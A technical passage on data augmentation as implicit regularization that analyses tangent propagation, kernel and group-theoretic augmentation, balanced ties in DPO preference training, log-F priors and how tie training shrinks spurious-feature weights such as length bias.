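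By these identities, adding more copies of the same size increases the fitting term and the penalty together, so the size of d limits the penalty's relative strength. A row has no such limit, because the developer can choose any λ.

### Penalties along a transformation

For a neural network, the corresponding explicit penalty applies to the slope of the output as the transformation begins. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1992), in *Tangent Prop*, introduced this method, tangent propagation, for recognizing handwritten characters. Let s(α, x) be the input x after a transformation of size α, such as a rotation by the angle α. The *tangent vector* τ is the rate at which the input changes with α at α = 0. To approximate it for a rotation, one rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel and divides by the angle. The method then adds

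μ Σ (slope of f at xᵢ along τᵢ)²

to the loss, where μ sets the strength. In a linear model whose transformation adds αv to the features, each example contributes μ(w·v)², the same as a row √μ·v with target 0. Several transformations need one tangent vector each. Combinations of small transformations need no further penalties, because a network with zero slope along horizontal and vertical shifts also has zero slope along diagonal ones.

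Simard and colleagues compared this penalty with transformed copies on a small problem, a function of one input with three flat stretches. One network trained on several points from each stretch, and another trained on one point per stretch with a penalty on the slope there. The network with the penalty needed about 1,300 sweeps through its data to reach stable performance, compared with about 8,000 for the other. Each sweep also took a little less time, so training was about ten times faster overall. Simard and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the copies being so similar to the originals that each adds little information. They also point out that strengthening the invariance with copies requires larger distortions, but the right answer is invariant only to small ones.

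Leen (1995), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, worked out when the two methods agree. For squared error, any model f and a random transformation g that leaves the outcomes unchanged, the loss on the transformed data is exactly the original loss plus

E[f(gx) − f(x)]² − 2E[(t − f(x))(f(gx) − f(x))].

The first term is an explicit penalty on changes in the model's output. The second measures how strongly those changes correlate with the model's errors. In a linear model, the two terms are E(w·d)² and −2E[(t − w·x)(w·d̄)], so the second term is the first-order shift described above.

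The correlation term is zero if the model is already invariant or equals the conditional mean of the outcome. For small transformations whose size α averages to zero, Leen drops this term by the same argument Bishop uses for input noise, which is the special case of random translations. This leaves the penalty of tangent propagation, with μ equal to the variance of α. With larger distortions, the terms that Leen's approximation omits start to matter, so the effect is not simply a larger penalty.

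In the previous section, Bishop's argument failed when the conditional mean was x², because noise on the input changes the right answer. This problem disappears if the conditional mean is invariant. A flexible model with enough data then reaches the conditional mean under either method, because the conditional mean minimizes the original loss and makes both of Leen's extra terms zero. This result holds for large transformations too, but it concerns only the minimizer. Leen cautions that the two methods may behave differently during training.

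A transformation can shift the average features even when its size averages to zero. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 30 degrees in either direction gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), with a mean of (0.87, 0). For a linear model on these coordinates, the average squared loss is (t − 0.87w₁)² + 0.25w₂², so the rotation penalizes w₂ but also shrinks the first feature by 13%. This shrinkage comes from the curvature of the transformation, which Leen's expansion includes as a term and tangent propagation ignores.

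### Fixed features and the data spectrum

A rotation changes the pixels of an image in a complicated way, but the linear formulas still apply if the model scores the image as w·φ(x), using fixed features φ(x). *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) analyses this case for any smooth convex loss. To first order, training on transformed copies is the same as training on the average features of each example's copies. Equivalently, it replaces the model's kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, with the average similarity between their transformed versions. The second-order correction is half the curvature of the loss times the variance of the score across the copies.

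Dao and colleagues also bound the distance between the weights learned with full augmentation and those learned with averaging alone. The distance is small when the copies' features vary little compared with the size of their mean. They assume that the curvature of the loss never falls below some positive number, which is true of squared error but not of the logistic loss at large margins.

In tests on MNIST digits, models were trained on the true augmented loss and on several approximations to it. An approximation with both averaging and the variance term came closest to the true loss. On test images, the model trained with it disagreed with the fully augmented model six to nine times less often than a model trained with only the variance term did.

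Averaging alone was enough for some classifiers. The accuracies below are for 10,000 fixed random features, with test images also rotated at random.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.1% | 39.4% |
| Rotated copies | 97.6% | 45.3% |
| Averaged features | 97.6% | 45.2% |

On MNIST, averaging took 54 seconds and using rotated copies took 220. However, this method also averages the features of test images, which ordinary augmentation leaves unchanged. Averaging made little difference for LeNet, a small neural network that learns its own features. Dao and colleagues suggest that the variance term may dominate in such models.

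Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, use the same decomposition to compare the penalties that different augmentations produce. If the copies leave the average features unchanged, the least-squares weights are

w = (XᵀX + nΛ)⁻¹Xᵀt,

where X holds the n training inputs as rows, t the outcomes, and Λ is now the average covariance of the copies. The same weights result from a three-step procedure. First, rescale the inputs by Λ^(−1/2), which compresses the directions that the augmentation varies most. Then fit an ordinary ridge regression with penalty n, and finally convert the weights back to the original scale. Augmentation therefore changes the *spectrum* of the data, meaning the variances along its principal directions, before a uniform ridge penalty applies.

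For uncorrelated features, augmentation multiplies each least-squares weight by v/(v + a), where v is the feature's variance in the data and a is the variance that augmentation adds. Suppose two features have variances of 4 and 1. Adding noise of variance 1 multiplies their weights by 0.8 and 0.5, so it shrinks the weight of the higher-variance feature less. Dropping out half of all values adds variances of 4 and 1, which multiplies both weights by 0.5. Dropout therefore removes the lighter shrinkage that ridge gives to high-variance features. Lin and colleagues find that this flattening of the spectrum often harms regression when there are more features than examples.

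They also note that, conversely, Gaussian noise with covariance matrix A produces exactly the penalty wᵀAw, provided that penalty is never negative. Any such quadratic penalty on the weights is therefore equivalent to some augmentation in least squares. The exact equivalence with ridge fails when the augmentation shifts the average features, because the training inputs then have a different distribution from the test inputs.

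### Averaging over a group

Augmentation can also help without adding any penalty to the expected loss. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) studies transformations that form a *group*, meaning that combining two of them or undoing one gives another transformation in the set. Rotations form a group, and so do reorderings of a list. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all its transformed versions. Chen and colleagues first assume *exact invariance*, which means that transformed data have the same distribution as the original data.

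With the two graders, exact invariance means that essays with scores 4 and 2 are as common as essays with scores 2 and 4, and receive the same marks on average. Augmentation then leaves the expected loss unchanged for every choice of weights. The augmented loss still splits into averaging and flattening, but the two parts add up to a loss that the original data would also approach with enough examples. An explicit penalty on w₁ − w₂ does change the expected loss, raising it for every model with unequal weights.

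What augmentation changes here is the random error from a limited sample. For any quantity f that one computes from an example X, let f̄ be its average over the orbit. Chen and colleagues show that

Cov f(X) = Cov f̄(X) + E[Cov over the orbit].

Averaging therefore preserves the mean and removes the part of the variance that comes from variation within orbits. Applied to the gradient of the loss, the formula gives the gain in accuracy of the trained weights in large samples. The gain is large if the gradient varies a lot within orbits and zero if it does not vary. One simulation estimated the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution that was symmetric under reversing the order of the coordinates, and augmentation halved the mean squared error.

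One can also impose the invariance as a constraint. A linear model with weights w is invariant to multiplying its features by a matrix g if gᵀw = w. For the two graders, this means w₁ = w₂. Chen and colleagues compare this constraint with a form of augmentation that fits the weights separately under each transformation and averages the results. Both methods divide the mean squared error of the weights by p when there are p uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squares sum to one, and the invariance is to every reordering of the features. In other problems the constraint can be more accurate, but it may be hard to compute for a neural network.

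### When the transformation changes the right answer

These benefits depend on the label staying correct after the transformation. Mirroring a photograph of a cat is harmless, but a handwritten 2 is no longer a 2 when mirrored. Dao and colleagues developed a quick test for such problems that checks whether images of the same class have similar features after averaging over the transformation. On MNIST, the test favoured small rotations and correctly identified mirroring as harmful.

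Suppose a developer augments along a direction that matters. The data have one feature with variance 1, and the outcomes include noise with variance 10. The developer replaces each example with two copies, one with the feature raised by 1 and one with it lowered by 1. This adds 1 to the feature's variance, which halves the least-squares weight. The mean squared errors of the weight are then as follows.

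| True weight | Examples | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

Augmentation always helps when the feature is irrelevant, but when the feature matters, it helps only with fewer than 30 examples. Hastie describes the same trade-off for ridge regression, whose estimates are biased toward zero but vary less from sample to sample. With a fixed ridge penalty, the bias fades as the data grow. But augmentation adds copies in proportion to the data, so the weight stays at half its true value at any dataset size. Replacing the copies with an explicit penalty that grows with the dataset would leave the same bias.

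Chen and colleagues extend their theory to transformations that only approximately preserve the distribution, and find the same trade-off. Averaging over the orbit still reduces variance, but it introduces a bias whose upper bound grows with the distance between the original and transformed distributions. Augmentation helps when the variance reduction exceeds the bias.

How much a bias matters also depends on the task. Lin and colleagues give the example of doubling every feature in the training data, which halves the weights. On unaltered test inputs, a regression model then predicts half the correct value, but a classifier that uses only the sign of its output makes the same decisions as before.

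## What one added pair does to the loss

In least squares, adding a row with a target of zero is exactly equivalent to penalizing the weights along that row's direction. Preference data have no target of zero, because every label marks one response as better. A developer who wants the model to score two responses equally can instead add a balanced tie, which is the pair labeled once in each direction. Splitting the loss of a single label into two parts helps show the tie's effect.

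### A penalty and a push

The logistic loss of a strict pair with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). Taking a factor of e^(−m/2) out of the bracket gives

−log σ(m) = log[e^(−m/2)(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2))] = log(2cosh(m/2)) − m/2,

where cosh z = (e^z + e^(−z))/2 is the hyperbolic cosine. The first term has the same value at m and −m and is smallest at zero, so it penalizes the size of the margin. The second term is a *push*, a straight line that favours a larger margin with the same strength, ½, everywhere. Reversing the label reverses the push and leaves the penalty unchanged. At a margin of 2, for example, the penalty is 1.127 and the push subtracts 1, for a loss of 0.127. With the label reversed, the push adds 1 and the loss is 2.127.

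The slope of the penalty is ½tanh(m/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. It rises from 0 at a margin of zero towards ½ at large margins. As a strict pair's margin grows, the penalty cancels more of the constant push, so the pair has less effect. All of a pair's curvature comes from the penalty, so the curvature does not depend on the pair's label.

*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini et al., 2016) proves a general version of this split and traces the logistic case to Jaakkola and Jordan (2000). For many losses, the total over a dataset equals half the loss on a doubled dataset, in which every example appears with both labels and so forms a balanced tie, plus a linear term that contains all the labels. In a linear model, the labels therefore affect the loss only through the average of label times input. For a log-linear policy, this average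 is the mean feature difference between preferred and rejected responses. Two datasets with the same pairs and the same mean feature difference have the same loss for every setting of the weights, even if many individual labels differ.

The split depends on the loss function. For the squared loss (1 − m)², the penalty is 1 + m² and the push is 2m, so a balanced tie is exactly a ridge penalty on the margin. Patrini and colleagues note that the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) has no such split. Averaged over both labels, it equals 1 for every margin between −1 and 1, so a balanced tie does not shrink margins in that range.

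### The balanced tie

In a balanced tie of total weight one, each label has weight ½. The two pushes cancel, which leaves

½[−log σ(m)] + ½[−log σ(−m)] = log(2cosh(m/2)).

This is an explicit penalty by the strictest of the three standards, because a developer could replace the tie with a log(2cosh(m/2)) term in the loss without changing the training. The derivation requires only that the loss depend on the model through the margin, so it holds for a log-linear policy, a separate reward model and a language model of any size trained with DPO. If the tie appears as two rows of full weight, its total weight is two, so the penalty doubles.

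In DPO, all margins are zero at the start of training, so a balanced tie has no effect at first. Once other pairs move its margin, the tie pulls it back toward zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives the factor ½tanh(m/2) for log-linear policies and points out that a tie changes nothing if the trained model already gives both responses the same implicit reward.

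The penalty is about log 2 + m²/8 for small margins and about |m|/2 for large ones. The table compares it, without the constant log 2, to the ridge penalty m²/8. The pull is the slope of each penalty.

| Margin | Tie penalty | m²/8 | Pull of the tie | Pull of m²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.325 | 2.000 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
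| 8 | 3.307 | 8.000 | 0.500 | 2.000 |

The tie penalty never exceeds log 2 + m²/8. This follows from a bound by Jaakkola and Jordan, which *Logistic Variational Bayes Revisited* (2024) describes as the most notable way to make certain averages of the logistic loss computable. The bound is a family of parabolas, each of which touches the loss at two margins, t and −t, and lies above it elsewhere. For the tie penalty, the parabola that touches at t has the coefficient tanh(t/2)/(4t) on m². At a margin of t, a tie therefore has the same gradient as a ridge penalty with that coefficient. The coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.125 near zero to 0.060 at a margin of 4 and 0.031 at 8.

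Suppose 99 strict pairs all have the same margin m. Without a penalty, training would increase m forever. Adding one balanced tie with the same margin stops it at 5.3, whereas adding the ridge penalty m²/8 would stop it at about 4.5. With 99 balanced ties, m stops at 1.10, and with 99 copies of m²/8, at about 1.04. A single tie guarantees a finite solution here, but it takes many more to keep m in the range where a tie resembles a ridge penalty.

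### Soft labels

A *soft label* q gives weight q to the first response as winner and weight 1 − q to the second. The loss becomes

log(2cosh(m/2)) − (q − ½)m.

A pair with soft label q has the same penalty as before, but its push has strength q − ½. A balanced tie has q = ½, so software that accepts soft labels can represent it in one row. The loss is smallest at the margin m = log(q/(1 − q)), where σ(m) = q.

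Soft labels are useful for near-ties. If judges prefer the first response 60% of the time, the correct push is 0.1 and the best margin is 0.41. Treating the pair as a balanced tie leaves out this push and pulls the margin towards zero instead of 0.41. Moya and colleagues argue that near-ties have much the same effect as exact ties, which is plausible here because the missing push is only a fifth of a strict pair's.

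In DPO, however, even a small preference margin can mean a large change in probabilities. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the odds between two responses under an ideal DPO model as the reference model's odds times (q/(1 − q))^(1/β), where q is the probability that the first response is preferred. With q = 0.6, this factor is 1.5 if β = 1 but about 58 if β = 0.1. A developer who treats this near-tie as an exact tie at β = 0.1 would train the model to keep the reference odds when the ideal odds are about 58 times higher.

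### Other kinds of synthetic pair

The table applies the same split to the main kinds of synthetic pair, each with total weight one. In the last row, m is the margin of the original pair before editing.

| Added pair | Effect | Penalty | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie labelled both ways | Penalty | log(2cosh(m/2)) | None |
| Near-tie with soft label q | Both | log(2cosh(m/2)) | q − ½ towards the first response |
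| Tie with one random label | Both | log(2cosh(m/2)) | ½ in a random direction, typically √n/2 in total for n ties with the same margin |
| Tie labelled in one direction | Both | log(2cosh(m/2)) | ½ towards the marked winner, n/2 in total |
| Pair inverted to offset a bias | Both | log(2cosh(m/2)) | ½ against the bias |
| Strict pair with one attribute edited and the label kept | Penalty on the attribute, plus the original strict loss | About σ(m)(1 − σ(m))/2 per unit variance of the edit's effect on the margin: 0.125 at m = 0, 0.023 at m = 3 | None on the attribute if the edits average to zero |

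Labeling each tie with a coin flip is simpler than adding it with both labels, and it balances the pushes on average, but some push usually remains in any one dataset. Suppose 100 ties have the same margin. The labels typically split about 55 to 45, which leaves a total push of 5, compared with 50 if all the labels agreed. Trained on these ties alone, the model would settle at a margin of 0.20 instead of zero. With 10,000 ties, the typical error is 0.02. The error shrinks as the developer adds ties because, with n ties, the total push grows as √n while the penalty grows as n.

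This averaging works only if the ties share a direction. In a lookup table, each tie has its own margin, so no other tie can cancel its push, and the model learns the random label. Both papers on tie training analyse balanced labels but use random ones in their experiments. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate a tie's effect by averaging over both labels, but for training they flip a coin once per tie and keep the result for every run. Their training data therefore add a random push to the exact penalty described in their analysis.

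**Ties labelled in one direction.** A tie whose label always favours the same kind of response is a strict pair. Such ties also arise by accident when a dataset requires a winner. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *TODO* from a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. GPT-4 gave two answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois the same quality score of 8.5, but the dataset marks the one that ends with the line "Confidence: 95%" as preferred. At a margin of zero, DPO still raises the probability of this answer relative to the other.

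One such label does little harm. Over many ties, the labels' effects largely cancel if the marked winners have nothing in common, as with random labels. If the winners share a feature, such as a stated confidence level, the effects add up and the model learns to favour that feature. Moya and colleagues warn of this bias and recommend random labels instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues (whose experiments a later section covers) marked the translation with the higher automatic quality score as the winner of each tie, however small the difference.

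A developer can also deliberately push the reward away from an unwanted feature by adding inverted pairs, in which the response with that feature loses. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length, all by the same amount, and annotators preferred the longer answer in 60 of them. If the margin m is the reward of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one, the total loss is 100 log(2cosh(m/2)) − 10m, which is smallest at m ≈ 0.41.

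| Added to the 100 pairs | Resulting margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| 20 balanced ties | 0.34 |
| 900 balanced ties | 0.04 |
| 20 pairs in which the shorter answer wins | 0 |
| 40 pairs in which the shorter answer wins | −0.29 |

Like a ridge penalty, balanced ties shrink the margin but never reverse it. Inverted pairs shift the margin, as Park and colleagues' length term does. Adding twenty inverted pairs removes the length bias completely, but the developer has to know to add exactly twenty. If annotators had favoured the longer answer in only 55 pairs, the same twenty would make the model favour shorter answers.

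**Edited strict pairs.** Another method is to take a strict pair, change one attribute of a response and keep the label. For example, a developer might add a compliment to the better answer in one copy and to the worse answer in another. If a compliment changes an answer's reward by d, the two copies have margins m + d and m − d. The changes average to zero, so the push stays the same as in the original pair. The penalty rises by

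½[log(2cosh((m + d)/2)) + log(2cosh((m − d)/2))] − log(2cosh(m/2)) ≈ ½σ(m)(1 − σ(m))d².

This is Wager and colleagues' penalty from the section on noisy inputs, with the edit replacing the noise. Its strength depends on how confident the model is about the original pair. If d = 2, the exact increase is 0.434 when m = 0 but only 0.111 when m = 3. For a balanced tie between an answer and the same answer with a compliment, the increase is 0.434 in either case, because the tie's margin is d alone. Edited pairs therefore lose much of their effect on the unwanted attribute once the model ranks the original answers confidently, but the effect of ties doesn't change.

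Edited copies also repeat the original preference, so unlike ties, they give that comparison more weight in training. If the developer adds compliments only to the better answers, the shifting effect from the previous section appears. To first order, it pushes the model towards compliments with a strength of 1 − σ(m) per unit of d, which is ½ when the margin m is 0 and 0.047 when it is 3.

### The same penalty in medical statistics

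Medical statisticians use balanced ties to stabilize logistic regression when data are scarce. The coefficient w is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the factor by which an exposure multiplies the odds of a disease. With few cases, the estimated odds ratio can be implausibly large. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) cites a cohort study that estimated an odds ratio of 60 for newborn deaths after hydramnios (excess amniotic fluid), using a model with 14 variables and only 17 deaths.

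Greenland and Mansournia (2015), in *Penalization, bias reduction, and default priors*, proposed a remedy that uses the log-F(k, k) distribution as a prior for w. In the form that Gosho and colleagues give, it adds

k log(1 + e^w) − kw/2

to the loss. By the identity above, this equals k log(2cosh(w/2)). The log-F(1,1) prior is therefore exactly one balanced tie of total weight one with margin w. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* notes that k is the number of observations the prior adds. To apply the prior with ordinary software, one adds a record in which the exposure is 1 and every other input, including the intercept, is 0. The record counts as k/2 cases with the disease and k/2 without.

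Gosho and colleagues cite a 2017 study of blood clots by Masuda and colleagues as an example of sparse data. Clots occurred in 2 of 5 patients with vascular disease and in 12 of 153 without it, an odds ratio of 7.8. Adding one log-F(1,1) record for vascular disease reduces the estimate to about 5.6.

The prior also measures the strength of a tie. A log-F(1,1) prior has a variance of 9.87 and places the odds ratio between 1/648 and 648 with 95% probability. Entering the tie as two full rows gives a log-F(2,2) prior, with a variance of 3.29 and a 95% range of 1/39 to 39. The ridge penalty w²/8 has the same curvature at zero as the log-F(1,1) prior, but it corresponds to a normal prior with a variance of 4 and a 95% range of about 1/50 to 50. The tie therefore allows much larger effects than the ridge penalty that approximates it. In a preference model, e^m is the odds that a judge prefers the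 first response, so a single tie is compatible with odds of several hundred to one. A hundred ties with the same margin form a log-F(100,100) prior, which has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

Whether this tolerance for large effects is good depends on the problem. Gelman (2014) compared Greenland and Mansournia's proposal with a Cauchy prior he and his co-authors had recommended. The Cauchy penalty grows only logarithmically, so it barely restrains very large coefficients. Gelman thought this was useful when some coefficients really are enormous, but he found the recommended version too weak in general and thought log-F priors might do better for most problems. The tie penalty grows linearly, which is faster than the Cauchy penalty but slower than ridge.

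Adding data to represent a prior is older than the log-F proposal. Greenland and Christensen (2001) used the technique in a study of 87 diet items in 362 people, and used ordinary software to reproduce results that had previously required special programs. Discacciati, Orsini and Greenland (2015), in *Approximate Bayesian logistic regression via penalized likelihood by data augmentation*, describe a command for the statistics package Stata that automatically computes and adds the records.

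### Models in which a tie is a separate outcome

The Bradley–Terry model allows only a win or a loss, so a balanced tie expresses equality as two contradictory wins. Two extensions of the model from the 1960s and 1970s give ties their own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues built both into DPO.

The Rao–Kupper model (1967) assumes that judges cannot perceive small differences and declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. The probability that the first response wins falls from σ(m) to σ(m − α), and the probability of a tie is

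(ν² − 1) σ(m − α) σ(−m − α), where ν = e^α.

Up to a constant, the loss of a tie with margin m and threshold α is −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α). This is the sum of the losses for two opposite wins, with the threshold subtracted from each margin. As α approaches zero, the slope of this loss with respect to m approaches the slope from entering the tie as two full-weight rows, one with each response as the winner.

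The Davidson model (1970) keeps the ratio of the two winning probabilities at e^m, as in Bradley–Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to their geometric mean. Dividing the numerator and denominator of its formula by the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths gives a tie probability of ν/(cosh(m/2) + ν), where ν here controls how common ties are. Up to constants, the loss is log(cosh(m/2) + ν) for a tie and log(cosh(m/2) + ν) − m/2 for a win. The split into a penalty and a push therefore carries over exactly, with the same penalty for both outcomes, a push of strength ½ for a win and no push for a tie. As ν approaches zero, the penalty becomes log(2cosh(m/2)), up to a constant. In this sense, a balanced tie of total weight one is a Davidson tie in the limit where ties are very rare.

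Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in the Davidson model. Guo and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper form with α = 0.5, so evenly matched responses tie about a quarter of the time. These settings produce different penalties.

| Loss of one tie | Curvature at m = 0 | Pull at m = 1 | Pull at m = 4 | Largest pull |
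|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tie, total weight one | 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.482 | 0.5 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.375 | 0.366 | 0.942 | 1 |
| Rao–Kupper, α = 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.960 | 1 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.381 | 0.5 |

At small margins, one Rao–Kupper tie with ν = 3 adds as much curvature to the loss as one and a half balanced ties, and one Davidson tie adds as much as half a balanced tie. A developer could match these curvatures by changing the weight of the balanced ties, but the penalties would still differ at larger margins. For example, the gradient from one and a half balanced ties never exceeds 0.75 in size, while the gradient from the Rao–Kupper tie approaches 1.

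Guo and colleagues found that their results changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.8. The curvature of a tie falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 over this range, which may be part of the reason.

Switching to the Rao–Kupper model also changes the loss on strict pairs. At a margin of zero, the gradient of this loss with respect to the margin has magnitude ½ in the Bradley–Terry and Davidson models, but σ(α) in the Rao–Kupper model, which is 0.75 for ν = 3. Comparing plain DPO with balanced ties to DPO with the Rao–Kupper model therefore tests both a stronger penalty on ties and a larger gradient from strict pairs.

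## Ties in a model with fixed features

In a log-linear policy, a balanced tie penalizes the model's weights as well as its margin at one pair. Moya and colleagues worked out how much this reduces a model's reliance on spurious features. Their theory assumes small margins, and the two responses in each tie have the same causal features but different spurious ones.

### The optimum for strict pairs

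Let θ̃ = θ − θ_ref be the change in the weights from the reference model. When margins are small, the average DPO loss over strict pairs is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) μ·θ̃ + (β²/8) θ̃ᵀΣθ̃,

where μ is the mean of the feature difference Δφ and Σ = E[ΔφΔφᵀ] holds the mean squares and mean products of its components. The linear term collects the pushes of the strict pairs and the quadratic term collects their penalties. The loss is smallest at

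θ̃ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ.

Suppose a model has one causal feature, content, and one spurious feature, length. On average, preferred responses exceed rejected ones by 0.10 units of content and 0.08 units of length. Both differences have a mean square of 1, and their mean product is 0.5. With β = 1, the formula gives a content weight of 0.16 and a length weight of 0.08.

To see where the length weight comes from, split the equation Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ into a causal part and a spurious part:

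Σ_cc θ̃_c + Σ_cs θ̃_s = (2/β) μ_c,
Σ_sc θ̃_c + Σ_ss θ̃_s = (2/β) μ_s.

Multiplying the causal equation by Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ and subtracting it from the spurious one eliminates θ̃_c and leaves

S θ̃_s = (2/β)(μ_s − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c), where S = Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs.

The factor Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ is the slope from regressing length differences on content differences. In the example the slope is 0.5, so a content advantage of 0.10 predicts a length advantage of 0.05, but preferred responses are 0.08 longer. Doubling the unexplained 0.03 and dividing by S = 0.75 gives the length weight of 0.08.

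Moya and colleagues write the same weight as the sum of two terms. *Mean spurious bias* is proportional to μ_s, and *correlation leakage* arises because spurious and causal features vary together. In the example, mean bias contributes +0.213 and leakage contributes −0.133. Leakage is negative here because the correlation is positive. If preferred responses had more content than rejected ones but the same average length, they would be short for their content, and the model would learn a length weight of −0.133.

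### The optimum with ties

Now let a fraction α of the training pairs be strict and the rest balanced ties, whose length differences have a mean square of σ². Balanced ties have no push, so they add only curvature, and only to the length weight. The optimum becomes

θ̃ = (2α/β) Σ_mix⁻¹ μ, where Σ_mix = αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie,

and Σ_tie has σ² in the length position and zeros elsewhere. With 20% ties and σ² = 4, the content weight in the example rises to 0.183 and the length weight falls to 0.034.

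An explicit penalty gives the same result. Dividing the combined loss by α turns it into the original strict loss plus

((1 − α)/α) · (β²/8) · σ² θ̃_s²,

up to a constant. With the numbers above, this is θ̃_s²/8. Adding θ̃_s²/8 to the strict loss changes the lower right entry of Σ from 1 to 2, and the formula again gives weights of 0.183 and 0.034. By the standards in the first section, the two methods have the same loss to second order.

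Let k = (1 − α)σ²/α, which is 1 in the example. The ties replace S with S + k and leave the right-hand side of the equation for θ̃_s unchanged, so they multiply the length weight by S/(S + k) = 0.43. Moya and colleagues give an upper bound on this factor,

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²),

where λ₀ is the mean square of the spurious differences in the strict pairs. The bound is 0.50 in the example. It is exact when the spurious and causal features are uncorrelated, and ties shrink the weight further than the bound requires when they are correlated.

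Moya and colleagues tested the bound on simulated data with five causal and five spurious features. They trained on 8,000 pairs with β = 0.3 and σ² five times λ₀, and varied the share of ties from 0% to 50%. The measured reductions followed the formula, which gives a factor of 0.32 at 30% ties and 0.17 at 50%.

**The effect on causal weights.** The causal equation can be rearranged as

θ̃_c = (2/β) Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c − Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs θ̃_s,

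which is 0.20 − 0.5θ̃_s in the example. As ties shrink the length weight, the content weight approaches 0.20, the value it would have in a model without a length feature. Moya and colleagues call this *causal decontamination*. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between matching causal and spurious features, ties reduced the distance between the causal weights and this target to about a fifth of its original value.

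The target is not always right. If judges favour length, a model without a length feature attributes part of that preference to content, because longer responses tend to have more content. This only changes the scale of the reward if there is a single content feature, but if there are several, those most correlated with length gain the most weight. Ties can therefore move some of the judges' length bias into the relative weights of the causal features.

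### What Theorem 6.2 assumes

Theorem 6.2 in the paper generalizes the shrinkage to several spurious features and relates it to performance in deployment. Suppose the average causal differences stay the same in deployment but the average spurious differences change by δ. To first order, the model's average log-likelihood of the correct preferences changes by (β/2)θ̃_s·δ. If the length advantage in the example reverses from 0.08 to −0.08, this change is −0.0064 for the model trained only on strict pairs and −0.0027 for the model trained with ties.

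The proof depends on Assumption D.2, which states that adding ties does not increase b_sᵀΣ_ss⁻¹b_s, where Σ_ss comes from the strict pairs. Here b_s is the *driving term*, the vector for which the spurious weights learned from strict pairs alone equal (2/β)Σ_ss⁻¹b_s. Ties change b_s as well as the curvature, because b_s depends on how the causal and spurious features interact.

With one spurious feature, the assumption needed for the upper bound always holds. S is at most λ₀, so the exact factor S/(S + k) cannot exceed λ₀/(λ₀ + k). The same argument works for several spurious features if they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, both among the strict pairs and among the ties.

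Ties that vary only some of the spurious features can violate it. Suppose a model has content, length and flattery features, each with a mean square of 1. Length and flattery are uncorrelated, but each has a mean product of 0.6 with content. The mean differences are 0.115 for content, 0.035 for length and 0.110 for flattery. Each set of ties makes up 20% of the data, with a mean square of 4 for each feature that varies. The formula then gives the weights below.

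| Training data | Content | Length | Flattery | Norm of spurious weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 0.200 | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| With ties that differ in length | 0.167 | −0.015 | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| With ties that differ in length and flattery | 0.223 | −0.032 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

Ties that differ only in length shrink the length weight toward zero, but that weight was negative and partly offset the flattery weight's effect on content-rich responses. Once it shrinks, the content weight falls and the flattery weight rises to compensate. The driving term grows, and the model relies more on spurious features overall. Moya and colleagues say the assumption rules out "adversarial tie designs", but a developer who knew about length bias and not about flattery could produce this one.

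The theorem's main inequality can hold despite the problem. Its left side measures the spurious weights learned with ties, using the spurious part of Σ_mix, and its right side measures the strict-only weights, using Σ_ss. Since Σ_mix includes the factor α, the left side can shrink even if the weights do not. For example, ties between identical responses would satisfy the inequality without changing any weight. In the length-only case above, the two sides are 0.109 and 0.112, so the inequality holds although the spurious weights have grown. A more informative inequality in the proof uses Σ_ss on both sides and correctly fails in this case.

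### Does spurious weight survive infinite data?

Moya and colleagues also claim, in Theorem 4.1, that the optimum of ordinary preference training "generically" has nonzero spurious weight if μ_s or Σ_sc is not zero. Theorem 5.3 bounds the loss in deployment by the sum of an estimation term, which falls roughly as 1/√n with n training pairs, and a shift term, which does not depend on n. More data from the same source would therefore leave the spurious weight in place.

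In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) state the conclusion more strongly, writing that training "will put nonzero weight on spurious features". They assume a reward that is linear in the features, no perfect correlation between causal and spurious features, labels that never favour the worse response, unlimited data and small margins.

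However, infinite data only brings the model to the minimum of the expected loss. Whether the model keeps any spurious weight depends on where that minimum lies, and in one important case the minimum has none.

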